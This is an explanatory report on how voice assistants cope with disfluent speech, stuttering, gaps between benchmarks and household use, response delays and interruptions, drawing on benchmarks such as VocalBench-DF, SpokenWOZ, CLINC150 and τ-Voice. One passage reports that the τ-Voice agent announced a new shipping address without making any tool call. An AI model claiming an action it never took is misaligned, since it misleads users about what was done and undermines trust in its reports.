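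The 20 configurations passed 18% of the Voice Editing conversations on average, the lowest average among the benchmark's four parts. Gemini 3 Pro Preview did best, with just under 50%. Pass rates would probably be much higher in ordinary use, because the benchmark consists of conversations in which contributors talked to GPT-4o Audio Preview or Gemini 2.5 Pro until the model made a mistake.

Most of these failures seem to come from reasoning. Gemini 2.5 Flash passed 26.5% of the Voice Editing conversations without extended thinking and 43.6% with it, on the same recordings. Gosai and colleagues also transcribed the speakers and replaced them with a slower, clearer synthetic voice. The average Voice Editing score rose from 30.2% to 33.7% for models answering in text and fell from 14.9% to 12.9% for models answering in speech. If the models had mainly been mishearing hesitant speech, the clearer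 voice should have helped far more, although some of the hesitations and corrections may also have been lost in transcription.

Answering aloud also seems to make models fail more often. GPT Realtime passed 22% of the Voice Editing conversations when it answered in text and 17% when it answered in speech. Similarly, in Voice Showdown, models chose the wrong language more often when they spoke.

Newer models score higher on the benchmark overall. *OpenAI Challenges Speech-to-Speech Leaders* reports 48% for GPT-Realtime-2, but that score combines all four parts of the benchmark, so it doesn't show how much of the gain came from handling self-corrections better.

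### Acting before the correction arrives

A model that can understand a correction may still fail if it acts too early. *Full-Duplex-Bench-v3* (Lin, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested this with 100 recordings of 12 people, some of them non-native speakers. Most of the recordings were made on the built-in microphones of everyday devices. The speakers made requests that required tool calls, such as searching for a flight and booking it. A system passed if it made exactly the right calls with the right details.

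| System | Fillers | Pauses | Hesitations | False starts | Self-corrections |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Realtime-1.5 | 62% | 56% | 70% | 67% | 59% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Native Audio | 62% | 44% | 60% | 42% | 47% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Live | 59% | 50% | 60% | 58% | 35% |
| Grok | 48% | 33% | 50% | 58% | 29% |
| Ultravox | 41% | 33% | 50% | 25% | 35% |
| Whisper, GPT-4o and speech synthesis | 45% | 44% | 60% | 50% | 18% |

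On average, the six systems passed 53% of the requests with fillers and 37% of those with self-corrections. In one request, the speaker changed the destination from Rome to Milan and the date from June 1 to June 3, and only GPT-Realtime-1.5 got full marks. Gemini 3.1 Flash Live searched for Rome more than two seconds before the speaker had finished. The cascade also searched for Rome, because Whisper had already finalised the first part of the transcript.

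In VocalBench-DF, Whisper and GPT-4o kept 99% of their accuracy on corrections, but they had the complete recording before they started. In live conversation, the cascade using the same two models passed 18% of the requests with self-corrections, compared with 45% of those with fillers. The tasks also differ, but the most likely cause is that GPT-4o sometimes never received the correction. Better speech recognition or reasoning wouldn't fix that, because the system has to either wait for the speaker to finish or be able to undo what it has done.

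Of the five systems without a separate recogniser, Grok had the lowest self-correction score and called a tool before the speaker had finished in 42% of cases. GPT-Realtime-1.5 had the highest score and called tools early least often, in 11% of cases. Five systems are too few to establish a pattern, and acting early isn't always harmful. An assistant that has searched for flights to Rome can easily search again for Milan, but it can't undo a ticket purchase so easily.

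These percentages come from very few recordings. The self-correction scores appear to come from only 17, of which GPT-Realtime-1.5 passed ten and the cascade three. Lin and colleagues also had no fluent versions of the same requests, so some of the difference between columns may be due to the tasks. For GPT-Realtime-1.5, the task mattered more than the disfluency, with a pass rate of 96% on finance requests and 31% on housing requests. The case for treating fillers and changes of mind separately therefore depends more on the agreement between several tests than on this table.

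### Transcripts in Hindi, Marathi and Bengali

Nearly all of this evidence is in English. In *Mind the Pause*, Kumar, Gain and Ekbal (2026) transcribed conversational Hindi, Marathi and Bengali from YouTube podcasts and interviews, using both Whisper and a recogniser built for Indian languages. About 30% of the transcribed sentences still contained a disfluency, so developers cannot rely on the recogniser to remove them.

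The leftover disfluencies made answers worse. For each language, experts wrote 100 questions about sentences with fluent and disfluent versions, and rated the answers of two small language models from 1 to 5. Disfluent text lowered the average rating by 0.4 to 0.7 points, less than the 0.5 to 1.6 points given in the paper's introduction. Even with fluent text, the best average was only 2.8. Both models have about 3 billion parameters. Small models did worst on corrections in VocalBench-DF, so a leading assistant's ratings would probably drop less.

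The program that Kumar and colleagues trained to mark words for removal was much more accurate on artificial disfluencies than on real ones. It marked every word correctly in 84% to 86% of test sentences with artificial disfluencies, which native speakers had edited to sound natural. On transcripts of real conversations, the figure was 63% in Hindi, 50% in Marathi and 33% in Bengali. VocalBench-DF's disfluencies are also artificial, so its high scores for strong models may be too optimistic.

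### People who stutter

About 1% of people stutter, and most of their requests contain disfluencies. They may repeat a sound ("p-p-pop"), stretch it, or block, meaning their speech stops for a moment although they know what to say next. In the Apple study *From User Perceptions to Technical Improvement*, Lea, Huang and colleagues (2023) surveyed 61 people who stutter and analysed recordings from 91; 53 people took part in both.

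Of the 59 participants who had used a voice assistant, 54% felt that it understood them only sometimes or less often. By contrast, 67% of all 61 participants said that strangers usually or always understood them, and 93% said so of friends and close contacts. The most common reasons for not using assistants more were getting cut off (61%) and being poorly understood (58%). Wake phrases worked only sometimes, rarely or never for 41% of participants.

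Getting cut off can also make the next attempt harder. One participant said of a smart speaker, "It creates a sense of having to rush which makes my speech worse." A benchmark of finished recordings cannot include this effect, because the speech was recorded before the assistant responded. Some phones let the user hold down a button while speaking, so the assistant doesn't have to detect when the request is over. All 27 participants with such a device found the button useful, and 14 called it extremely useful.

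Each participant recorded 121 commands in their own words, in a quiet place. In the clips that annotators labelled in detail, 59% of the utterances contained a repeated part of a word, 39% a block and 36% a stretched sound. Only 3% contained a filler such as "um". A test that adds fillers to fluent speech therefore measures almost nothing about how an assistant will work for these speakers. Repeating part of a word, their most common disfluency, also did the most damage to single words in VocalBench-DF.

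Apple's recogniser had word error rates of 13.6% to 49.2% for people with moderate or severe stutters, and often cut them off before they had finished. Without training a new recogniser, Lea and colleagues then adjusted the program that detects the end of a request, tuned the recogniser on stuttered speech, and removed repeated words and similar disfluencies from the transcript. For people with moderate to severe stutters, the system cut off 79% fewer requests and the word error rate fell from 25.4% to 9.9%. In a typical six-word command, that is a drop from about one and a half wrong words to a little over half a word.

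Cleaning the transcript helped here because the speakers were mostly repeating themselves. The same clean-up could hurt someone who corrects themselves, as in "seven, uh no, seven thirty", so a product that serves both kinds of speaker needs to distinguish repetitions from corrections.

The study gives better evidence about errors than about their consequences. Word error rate does not measure what share of requests failed. The survey covered people's experience with existing products, and Lea and colleagues did not ask whether the improved system made them more satisfied. The recordings date from 2020 and 2021, before assistants built on large language models. VocalBench-DF suggests that repeated sounds still cause problems for many newer models, though its stutters are synthetic and GPT-4o-audio kept 84% of its accuracy on the hardest type.

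Better recognition would not persuade everyone to use a voice assistant. When asked to imagine one that understood them accurately, 87% of the participants were at least somewhat interested. Others said they would still rather type because speaking takes physical effort. Of those familiar with assistants, 37% did not want other people to hear them talking to one.

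## How do everyday requests differ from the ones in tests?

Even a fluent, clearly recorded request can differ from the ones in benchmarks. Someone who says "turn the light off" in the kitchen means a particular lamp and will see within a second whether it went off. The best-known datasets for question answering and dialogue contain few requests like this, mainly because of how researchers collected the data.

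### Where the questions in SQuAD and MultiWOZ came from

The questions in Disfl-QA come from SQuAD, a set of 107,785 questions with answers. Rajpurkar, Zhang and colleagues (2016) paid crowdworkers $9 an hour to write them. A worker saw a paragraph from one of 536 Wikipedia articles, spent about four minutes writing up to five questions about it, and highlighted the words in the paragraph that answered each one. For a paragraph about rain and snow, one question is "What causes precipitation to fall?" and the answer is "gravity".

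The workers who wrote the test questions already knew the answers, and the tested system gets a paragraph that contains the answer. Someone who asks a voice assistant a question usually doesn't know the answer, may not know whether one exists, and doesn't supply a paragraph. The test questions are still not trivial, because the instructions encouraged workers to ask hard questions in their own words and the website blocked copying from the paragraph.

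Budzianowski, Wen and colleagues (2018) collected 10,438 typed conversations for *MultiWOZ*, a dialogue benchmark. In each conversation, one worker played a tourist and another played a clerk at an information centre in Cambridge, searching a database and typing replies. This is a "Wizard of Oz" set-up, in which a person plays the part of the computer.

The workers playing tourists followed instructions that software assembled from the categories in the database. In one example, the worker has to find a four-star hotel with free wifi in the centre, book it for three people for five nights from Monday, then book a moderately priced Australasian restaurant nearby for 18:30. *Where is the context?* (2020), a critique of dialogue datasets, describes the workers as "asked to want to achieve a certain goal".

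Some of the requests were deliberately impossible, but the instructions included an alternative for the worker to ask for, such as British food if Cambridge had no Australasian restaurant. Real tourists have to think of their own alternative, and they may give up or ask for something the database has no category for.

### What people ask a smart speaker for

A smart speaker's command history is better evidence of everyday use than a survey, because people forget most of what they ask. For *Music, Search, and IoT* (2019), Tawfiq Ammari of the University of Michigan and researchers at Mozilla and Yahoo collected the histories of 82 Alexa users and 88 Google Home users, 259,164 commands in all, and interviewed another 19 people. The three most common uses of both speakers were playing music, searching for information and controlling connected devices such as lamps and thermostats.

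Many of these commands are impossible to interpret from the words alone. Mozilla's *How people really, really use smart speakers*, a summary of the study, mentions a man who had to say "turn the kitchen light off" because his kitchen speaker didn't act on "turn the light off", though anyone standing in the kitchen would have known which light he meant. "Turn it down" depends on what is playing, where and how loudly, and "call Anna" depends on whose phone it is. Some requests can't succeed because the lamp is switched off at the wall or the song isn't part of the subscription. A good assistant would then explain the problem, which is a different skill from finding an answer in a paragraph.

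| | SQuAD | MultiWOZ | Smart speaker at home |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the request | A worker looking at the answer | A template | The user |
| What the right response depends on | One paragraph | A database and the conversation so far | The room, devices, contacts and subscriptions |
| If the request is impossible | Excluded by design | The instructions supply an alternative | The user has to work out why |

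Errors were common in the logs. Mozilla reports that 17% of the Google Home entries and 11% of the Alexa entries were either commands the device did not understand or conversation it mistook for a command. The two figures are not quite comparable, because the devices record errors differently. Both date from 2015 to 2017. The logs also don't show every failure, because if a speaker plays the wrong song, the entry may look like a success.

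More recent studies describe similar habits. People interviewed in Saudi homes for *Unplug, Mute, Avoid* (2025) used smart speakers to check the weather, set timers for the lights and cool a room in advance. One set reminders to take diabetes medication. A benchmark average gives every item the same weight, but a failed medication reminder matters far more than a failed song request.

Sometimes the assistant starts the exchange. *Interacting with Alexa* (2026) studies one Italian speaker with Down syndrome, whose Alexa gives reminders to take medication or to put on glasses before leaving home. One person's log cannot show how common such reminders are, but a test made up of users' requests leaves them out.

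Studies with real participants can also miss how people use voice assistants at home. TalkArena's volunteers could not switch on lamps or call contacts by voice, and they mostly asked for knowledge and advice.

### Distribution shift and the long tail

Machine-learning researchers call a difference between the data in a test and the data in use a distribution shift. The simplest kind is a change in the mix of requests. Suppose an assistant handles 95% of common requests correctly and 60% of rare ones. Its overall score is

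overall success = share of common requests × 95% + share of rare requests × 60%

If an assistant correctly handles 95% of common requests and 60% of uncommon ones, it scores 0.9 × 95 + 0.1 × 60 = 91.5% on a benchmark where 90% of the requests are common. In a household where only 60% of the requests are common, it scores 0.6 × 95 + 0.4 × 60 = 81%. The same assistant therefore fails more than twice as often in the household, on 19% of requests instead of 8.5%.

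Rare requests can make up 40% of the total because there are so many kinds of them, a pattern known as a long tail. If a thousand kinds of request each account for 0.04% of use, together they account for 40%. A benchmark of 500 requests drawn from real use would include each of these kinds only 0.2 times on average, so most would be missing, and the score would not measure how the assistant handles them.

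A developer who knows how often people make each type of request at home can correct for this kind of shift by weighting the score for each type accordingly. Weighting doesn't help with types of request that the benchmark lacks, or with requests whose correct response depends on where they are made. For example, the right response to "Turn the light off" depends on which room the speaker is in, and a test that supplies only the sentence leaves that out.

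### Requests outside the list

Before language models became standard, a typical assistant sorted each request into one of a fixed set of "intents", such as setting an alarm or checking a bank balance. People don't know the list, so they ask for things that aren't on it. *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction* (Larson, Mahendran and colleagues, 2019) introduced the benchmark now usually called CLINC150, which tests how systems handle such requests. It has 22,500 requests covering 150 intents, and 1,200 "out-of-scope" requests that match none of them.

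The out-of-scope requests are quite ordinary, for example "how are my sports teams doing" and "create a contact labeled mom". The measure is recall:

out-of-scope recall = out-of-scope requests recognised as such ÷ all out-of-scope requests

BERT, a leading language model of the time, chose the right intent for 96.9% of the requests on the list but recognised only 40.3% of the others as out of scope. It picked an intent for the remaining six in ten, so the user would have received an answer to a question they hadn't asked. Training BERT on more out-of-scope examples raised that share to 59.2%. The chatbot toolkit Rasa recognised the most out-of-scope requests of any system, 66%, but was less accurate than BERT on the listed intents.

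CLINC150 is a good example of how much the mix matters. The test portion has 4,500 requests within the list and 1,000 outside it, so BERT's overall accuracy is

(4,500 × 96.9% + 1,000 × 40.3%) ÷ 5,500 ≈ 86.6%

Out-of-scope requests are 18% of the test but cause about 81% of BERT's errors, so reporting only its 96.9% accuracy on in-scope requests leaves out most of its failures. The share of out-of-scope requests in homes could be higher or lower than 18%, because Larson and colleagues collected theirs from paid workers, partly by keeping requests that didn't match the intent the workers were asked to write for.

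Researchers still use CLINC150. For example, *A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) tests a new detection method on it. However, *Agentic Clustering* (2026), which uses language models to sort texts into categories, notes that two earlier papers on the same task dropped the out-of-scope requests. Without them, CLINC150 is another test in which every request fits a listed category.

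Today's assistants don't work from a list of 150 intents, so a CLINC150 score is only indirectly relevant to them. A language model that can search the web and knows which teams the user follows can answer the question about sport. The equivalent failure today is to act as though a missing tool exists, or to use the nearest one available. In a similar failure, the τ-Voice agent announced a new shipping address without making a tool call. A test that only checks which label the system chose can't detect a false announcement like this.

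### SQuAD questions read aloud

*NoiseQA* (Ravichander, Dalmia and colleagues, 2021) kept SQuAD's questions but changed how they reached the system. Three people read 1,190 of them aloud, and Google's speech recogniser transcribed the recordings. Three people also retyped the questions without being able to see or correct what they were typing.

| Model | Original text | Retyped | Synthetic voice | Human voice |
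|---|---|---|---|---|
| BiDAF | 72.0 | 68.3 | 66.4 | 57.6 |
| BERT | 84.7 | 81.8 | 77.0 | 67.1 |
| RoBERTa | 84.4 | 83.4 | 81.4 | 73.6 |

BERT's score fell by about 3 points when questions contained typing errors and by almost 18 when they were spoken. BERT and RoBERTa scored about the same on the original questions, but RoBERTa did more than 6 points better on the spoken ones, so the standard score didn't predict which model would handle speech better. The synthetic voice hurt performance much less than the human readers did, and the speech recogniser's word error rate was 17% for the synthetic voice and 31% for the people.

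Part of the loss came from missing punctuation rather than misheard words. Removing the punctuation from the original questions lowered BERT's score by 5.1 points, because it had learned to rely on question marks and commas, which speech recognisers usually omit. Ravichander and colleagues also examined 50 questions that BERT had answered correctly in text and wrongly in speech. The transcript was meaningless in 28% of them and had lost a name in 10%. For example, a question about the Panthers' defence became one about "Santa's defense".

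Judging by the VoiceBench scores, current models have overcome most of these losses on clear recordings. NoiseQA also measures only part of the difference between testing and use at home, because its speakers read aloud questions written by other people who could see the answer.

### Bookings made over the phone

*SpokenWOZ* (Si, Ma and colleagues, 2023) repeated the MultiWOZ dialogue design with real phone calls. The researchers recruited 250 people from countries including Canada, Singapore, China and South Africa, who recorded 5,700 conversations totalling 249 hours. The clerks in these calls searched the same Cambridge database that MultiWOZ used.

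Callers spread information out in ways that people who type rarely do. One caller gave an ID number four digits at a time and corrected the end of one group with "I'm sorry, 7 5 to 4". Another asked for a booking for "me, my parents and my grandparents". The clerk took this to mean five people and checked the number aloud, which was sensible because the caller could have meant more than two grandparents.

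The main score, joint goal accuracy, is the share of turns at which the system has every detail of the request right so far. A dialogue model called SPACE scored 57.5% on MultiWOZ and 22.7% on SpokenWOZ. Leaving out details that callers gave over several turns, such as spelled-out numbers, raised the SpokenWOZ score only to 27%, so those details were not the main problem. SpokenWOZ also has about half as many training conversations and adds a task in which the clerk collects personal details, which makes the comparison a little unfair to speech, but a drop of 35 points is still large.

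The best system trained on SpokenWOZ fulfilled the caller's requests in 52.1% of conversations. GPT-3.5, the model behind ChatGPT at the time, did so in 13.8% without any training on the task. Its rate rose to 39.5% when Si and colleagues gave it the correct details of each request and the matching database results, so much of its difficulty came from keeping track of what the caller wanted.

GPT-3.5 is far behind current models, so its scores are only of historical interest. *RealTalk-CN* (2025) is a newer speech and text benchmark for Chinese dialogue. τ-Voice is the closest current test in English, and the best systems now complete almost 80% of its tasks. τ-Voice and SpokenWOZ have made the speech more realistic, but both give the caller a goal to pursue, so the requests are no closer to those in the smart-speaker logs.

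### A fixed command and a chosen tool

The change from older assistants to language models affects everyday requests more than almost any others. An older assistant could handle a phone call with a fixed pattern, such as

`call [contact] on [home | work | mobile]`

Software compares the request with a pattern such as "Call [name] on [phone type]" and fills the first gap with a name from the contact list. "Call Anna on mobile" fits this pattern, but the assistant rejects "Get me Anna at the clinic" every time. Users soon learn which phrases work. PhoneArena describes Google Assistant as able to respond only to fixed commands. This is a simplification, because such assistants also used trained classifiers like those tested on CLINC150, but the set of possible actions was fixed, and each action had its own code.

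A language model instead receives the request along with the conversation so far and written descriptions of the available tools, such as those for placing calls, finding businesses and setting timers. It then outputs either a tool call or a reply. This means it can handle "get me Anna at the clinic" even if nobody anticipated that phrase, and can identify who "her" refers to in the next request. In Tom's Guide's *Why Siri never worked like ChatGPT*, a former Siri researcher attributes the old Siri's trouble with follow-up questions to a design from an earlier era of AI.

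The same flexibility allows new mistakes. The assistant might search for a business called Anna's Clinic, ask an unnecessary question or explain at length that it can't make calls. A language model's output is usually partly random and also depends on the earlier conversation, so a command that worked one day can fail the next. Users can't learn to avoid these failures as easily as they can learn to avoid a phrasing that never works.

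Developers can combine the two designs by sending simple timer commands to fixed code and everything else to the model. They then need a reliable way to identify the simple commands, and that step can also fail.

### Why a 2% failure rate is noticeable

People repeat household commands many times a week. On days when they used the device, the Google Home users in the 2019 study gave a median of ten commands. If an assistant carries out each command correctly with probability 98%, and failures are independent, the chance of a week without any failure is

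0.98⁷⁰ ≈ 0.24

or about 24%. The user can expect 1.4 failures a week.

| Success per command | Failure-free week at 10 commands a day | At 20 a day |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 3% | 0.1% |
| 98% | 24% | 6% |
| 99% | 49% | 24% |
| 99.9% | 93% | 87% |

The assistant would need to succeed about 99.85% of the time to give this user a 90% chance of a week without failures. Most benchmarks are too small to measure such differences. An assistant that passes 490 of 500 items scores 98%, but the 95% interval around that score runs from about 96.4% to 98.9%. At ten commands a day, that range is equivalent to about 0.8 to 2.5 failures a week.

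Failures on familiar commands are also easier to notice. Someone who asks a history question may never find out that the answer was wrong, but someone whose pasta timer doesn't ring will soon know. An assistant could therefore make fewer mistakes overall than its predecessor and still seem less reliable, if more of its mistakes involve timers.

Real failures cluster across requests, just as they do across the stages of a single request, so some households will have perfect weeks much more than 24% of the time and others will have almost none. People also stop asking for things that don't work, which raises the success rate in long-term users' logs even though the assistant hasn't improved.

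### Gemini replaces Google Assistant

Google began removing Assistant from phones on 4 September 2026. *Gemini fully replaces Google Assistant on Android* (Li, 2026) reports that the change was rolling out widely by the end of the month. In *Google has started killing Assistant on phones in favor of Gemini*, Simons (2026) could no longer find the option to switch back to Assistant on three Android phones. The removal also affects paired watches and Android Auto, though Search Engine Land reports that cars with Google's software built in keep Assistant.

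Google promised that Gemini would understand the same commands as Assistant and also let people speak naturally. Sharma (2026), in *Users say 'Gemini as the Google Assistant is a disaster'*, collected complaints from users in a Reddit discussion who disagreed. One person wrote that most of their attempts to make a call failed, that Gemini responded that contacts saved in the phone did not exist, and that it sometimes called a nearby business with a similar-sounding name instead. Another had used Assistant mainly for kitchen timers, and now asks a partner with an iPhone to set them. Others had to repeat commands that had worked before, or disliked the apologies and long explanations.

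These complaints are consistent with a model choosing a tool for each request instead of matching the request to a fixed pattern. A model that can search for businesses might call a nearby one by mistake, which can't happen with a pattern that accepts only names from the contact list. But nobody in the discussion had access to Gemini's internal records, so a speech recognition error or a missing permission could explain some of the failures.

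Forum posts are not a representative sample of users, because people whose timers work have little reason to join a discussion with "disaster" in its title. The number of complaints is also weak evidence of how often commands fail. If a million people each gave ten commands a day and 99.9% of them succeeded, there would still be 10,000 failures a day. The posts show that Gemini sometimes fails at calls, timers and alarms, but not how often, or whether Assistant failed less.

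A forced switch might also look worse than it is because long-term users of Assistant had years to find phrases that worked and drop requests that didn't. They brought those habits to Gemini but haven't had years to adjust to it, so some of the complaints may fade as they adapt. Complaints about random failures will not fade, because users can't avoid those failures by rephrasing.

### Alexa+ and the new Siri

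Amazon reports much more favourable figures for Alexa+, its replacement for the old Alexa. Amazon (2026) describes Alexa+ as a completely new design that runs on language models from Amazon and Anthropic. It says that tens of millions of people joined the early-access programme, used Alexa+ more than twice as much as the old Alexa, and moved from "simple, formulaic requests" to more complex ones. In an earlier announcement, Amazon reported twice as many conversations, three times as many purchases and five times as many recipe requests. By July, Amazon's *Alexa+ launches new ways to build experiences* (2026) put the overall increase at two to three times.

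An increase of that size is good evidence that many people find Alexa+ useful for something, but weaker evidence that the old commands work. Someone who has to ask three times for a timer produces three interactions, and people who sign up for early access are probably more enthusiastic than most. Heavier use also means more failures at the same success rate. If 98% of commands succeed, going from ten commands a day to twenty lowers the chance of a week without a failure from 24% to 6%.

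The figures also show that a product can cause its own distribution shift. If Alexa+ leads people to ask for recipes and restaurant bookings, a test based on old Alexa logs will contain too many song requests and too few bookings, even if it matched household use when developers built it.

Reviewers disagree about Alexa+, partly because they want different things from it. Consumer Reports calls it a mostly good chatbot and agent with some glitches, and rates its general knowledge as equal to ChatGPT's and Gemini's. Hood (2026), in *4 Reasons Why Alexa+ Is Actually Worth Paying For In 2026*, lists more natural conversation as an advantage. The reviewer in mobiFlip's *Ich habe Alexa+ getestet und nach einer Woche entnervt wieder abgeschaltet* (2026) had used Alexa for years for lights, timers, alarms, shopping lists and radio. That reviewer turned Alexa+ off after a week, complaining that Amazon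 had spoiled the things that used to work. A test of general knowledge would predict Consumer Reports' opinion fairly well, but it would not help predict the mobiFlip reviewer's.

Not everyone preferred the old Alexa, however. *4 Reasons Why People Ditch Their Alexa Devices* (Schmid, 2026) lists lost interest, disappointing performance, advertising and privacy among the reasons people give up on the devices, and notes that ChatGPT made Alexa seem limited. A more reliable timer would have made little difference to these users.

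The new Siri's most praised ability, finding information in a user's email and messages, depends on personal data that public benchmarks lack. In *4 Of The Biggest Problems I Have With Siri AI* (Persaud, 2026), the reviewer calls it a huge upgrade. Siri found her holiday dates in her email within seconds, then found a friend's message confirming a free airport transfer. A public dataset can't contain her messages, so a developer who wants to test this ability has to create realistic emails and messages for a fictional person.

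Her complaints concern an even earlier stage than choosing a tool. Siri sometimes accepted a question and then went silent. When she spoke to her watch, her iPhone often answered instead, even from another room, and sometimes the watch didn't respond even when the phone was nowhere near. She found Gemini better at working out which device she was talking to. Like the other reviews, hers is one person's experience, but the problem of the wrong device answering barely comes up in the Reddit complaints about Gemini and cannot occur in a benchmark that simulates only one device.

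## How do delays and interruptions affect the experience?

An assistant can understand a request correctly and still respond at the wrong moment. It may cut the speaker off, stay silent so long that they wonder whether it heard them, or answer a remark meant for someone else. Experiments show that people dislike waits of several seconds in spoken conversation. There is much less evidence on whether they care about the fractions of a second that separate the leading products, or on how often an assistant has to interrupt people before they stop using it.

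### Half a second of silence or a full second

A turn-based assistant waits for a set length of silence before it answers. Suppose someone says "call Anna at the", pauses for 0.8 seconds to remember where Anna is today, and then says "clinic". Suppose also that the assistant needs 0.7 seconds after the set silence to prepare a reply.

| | Threshold of 0.5 s | Threshold of 1.0 s |
|---|---|---|
| During the 0.8 s pause | Treats "call Anna at the" as the whole request | Keeps listening |
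| What the speaker notices | A reply that starts 0.4 s after they resume talking | Nothing |
| Wait after a request with no pause | 1.2 s | 1.7 s |

The longer threshold lets this request finish but adds half a second to every reply, including replies to people who never pause. If repeating a request takes five seconds, the longer threshold saves time overall when more than one request in ten (0.5 ÷ 5) contains a pause of between half a second and a second. Someone who stutters could easily pause that often, though someone who only sets timers might not.

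*Talking Turns* (Arora, Lu and colleagues, 2025) points out that silences within one person's turn tend to be longer than silences between speakers, so no silence threshold works well for everyone. Better detectors also use words and intonation. For example, "Call Anna at the" is an incomplete request, however long the silence after it. *TurnBench* (2026) compared 14 systems on recorded conversations. The best one, which predicts upcoming speech, detected 84.5% of turn endings with a median delay of 0.37 seconds.

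### The gap between human speakers

People answer each other much faster than this. *Universals and cultural variation in turn-taking in conversation* (Stivers and colleagues, 2009) compared ten languages. The average gap before the answer to a yes-or-no question was 0.21 seconds, with averages for individual languages from 0.01 seconds in Japanese to 0.47 in Danish, according to *Acquisition of turn-taking in sign language conversations*. A later study of 24 languages, cited in *Human turn-taking development*, found an average of 0.06 seconds.

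Finding a word and preparing to say it takes at least 0.6 seconds, as *Gesture, spatial cognition and the evolution of language* notes, so people must start planning a reply while the other person is still talking. A cascaded assistant usually starts after the other person has stopped. *Perfecting Human-AI Interaction at Clinical Scale* (2026) breaks the resulting delay into parts:

delay = detecting the end of the turn + finishing the transcript + first words from the language model + first synthesised sound + playback

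Published delays often leave out part of the wait, so Popoca Moran, de Avila-Armenta and colleagues (2026) measured it from the listener's side in *Latency, Speech Recognition and Turn-Taking in Voice Agents for Spanish Phone Negotiation*. They played the same recorded lines to GPT-Live and to two cascades, built with the Pipecat and LiveKit software. GPT-Live's own timestamps showed a reply after 0.8 seconds, close to the figure OpenAI publishes, but the listener waited 2.4 seconds. Most of the difference was the time the audio took to travel to OpenAI's service and back. Using a tool added about a second in all three systems, more than any difference between the systems.

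He, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *InteractionBench*, also measured delays where the user would hear them.

| Speakers | Typical wait |
|---|---|
| People answering yes-or-no questions | 0.2 s |
| Three voice systems in τ-Voice's realistic calls | 0.9 to 1.2 s |
| GPT-Live, GPT-Realtime-2.1 and Gemini 3.1 Flash Live in InteractionBench | 1.1 to 1.5 s |
| GPT-Live and two cascades in Spanish negotiations | 2.4 to 3.1 s |

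GPT-Live took 1.2 seconds to respond in one study and 2.4 seconds in the other. The figures differ partly because Popoca Moran and colleagues measured the time until the answer began, ignoring short fillers.

### Interruptions, "mm-hmm" and speech meant for someone else

A full-duplex assistant must also decide what to do when it hears speech while it is talking. It should stop if the user says "wait, I meant Thursday", but carry on if the user says "mm-hmm", which only shows that they are following. It should also carry on if the user is talking to a child or the voice comes from a television.

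*Full-Duplex-Bench v1.5* (Lin, Kuan and colleagues, 2025) tested these four situations with about 500 synthetic recordings. The table shows how often each system did the right thing, which was to answer an interruption and continue in the other three situations.

| System | Interruption | "Mm-hmm" | Talking to someone else | Background speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o Realtime | 78% | 70% | 2% | 4% |
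| Freeze-Omni | 72% | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| Moshi | 50% | 6% | 19% | 7% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Live | 33% | 93% | 99% | 30% |
| Amazon's Nova Sonic | 24% | 98% | 90% | 98% |

GPT-4o Realtime stopped within a quarter of a second of an interruption, but answered 91% of the remarks addressed to someone else. Nova Sonic ignored almost everything, including most real interruptions. The four columns average 78% for Nova Sonic and 39% for GPT-4o Realtime, yet someone alone in a quiet room would probably find GPT-4o Realtime much easier to talk to. In a busy kitchen it would be the other way round. All five systems are now old, but the trade-off also appears in τ-Voice, where OpenAI's newer system replied to every turn and reacted to nearly every cough.

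Misinterpreting an "mm-hmm" can also change the outcome of a call. In the Spanish negotiations, the assistant tried to agree a price with a haulage company. When the simulated haulier said "ok" over the assistant's speech just to show he was listening, the assistant went on to register an agreement in three of 15 calls with Pipecat, two of 15 with LiveKit and none with GPT-Live. These counts are too small to compare the systems precisely, but even one false agreement would matter a good deal to the company hiring the lorry.

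Accuracy measures usually miss delays and interruptions unless they ruin the final result. Ray and colleagues found that in τ-Voice's realistic calls, xAI's system completed the most tasks but cut callers off nearly once per turn. Google's system interrupted far less often but failed to respond to almost a third of what callers said.

### How false wake-ups arise

A wake-phrase detector scores each short stretch of sound on how closely it resembles the phrase, and activates the assistant when the score passes a threshold. Lowering the threshold means people have to repeat themselves less often, but similar-sounding words activate the assistant more often.

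Even a very accurate wake-word detector will make mistakes because it listens all day. Suppose it checks the sound ten times a second while a television is on for four hours. That is 144,000 checks, so an error rate of one in 100,000 produces between one and two false wake-ups an evening. Question-answering benchmarks don't measure false wake-ups, so even a detector that activated the assistant at every sound would not lower its score.

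The wake phrase also helps only at the start of a conversation. Once a full-duplex session is open, the assistant has to judge whether each new voice is addressing it, and GPT-4o Realtime often failed to do this correctly.

### GPT-Live without a turn detector

Uberti and Malkani (2026) explain in *How we built a realtime system for responsive voice AI* that in OpenAI's earlier voice systems, the language model could start only after a much smaller model, the turn detector, had decided that the user was finished.

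GPT-Live has no turn detector between the user and the voice model. Audio flows into the model continuously, and many times a second the model decides whether to speak, listen, pause, interrupt or use a tool. It still has to detect when someone has finished speaking, but it can use all the audio so far, including the words and the tone of voice.

A model that has to keep up with live speech has little time to solve hard problems, so GPT-Live hands them to a text model (GPT-5.5 at launch). The voice model can keep talking while it waits. To shorten the wait, OpenAI's servers load the conversation into the text model before the voice model first needs help. A slow search delays the result but doesn't interrupt the audio, though Uberti and Malkani acknowledge that users will notice if an answer takes long enough.

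Before launching GPT-Live, OpenAI sent a small share of real ChatGPT voice sessions to both the old system and the new one. The test revealed delays that shorter trials had missed, such as those caused by connecting users to distant servers. But users heard only the old system, so the test couldn't show whether they liked GPT-Live's timing.

In a separate preference test by OpenAI, GPT-Live-1 beat Advanced Voice Mode 75.7% of the time, and the smaller GPT-Live-1 mini beat it 69.2% of the time. *One Model Talks, Another One Thinks* points out that OpenAI compared GPT-Live only with its own earlier product. Better timing may account for only part of the preference, because the new system also gave better answers. At its high reasoning setting, it scored 84.2% on a test of graduate-level science, compared with 45.3% for Advanced Voice Mode.

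Measurements by Agora, which sells live-audio technology, suggest that GPT-Live's main speed advantage over Advanced Voice Mode is consistency. Its median reply came only 0.2 seconds sooner, but one in ten of Advanced Voice Mode's replies took more than 2.3 seconds, nearly twice its median. GPT-Live's slow replies took only about 0.1 seconds longer than its typical ones.

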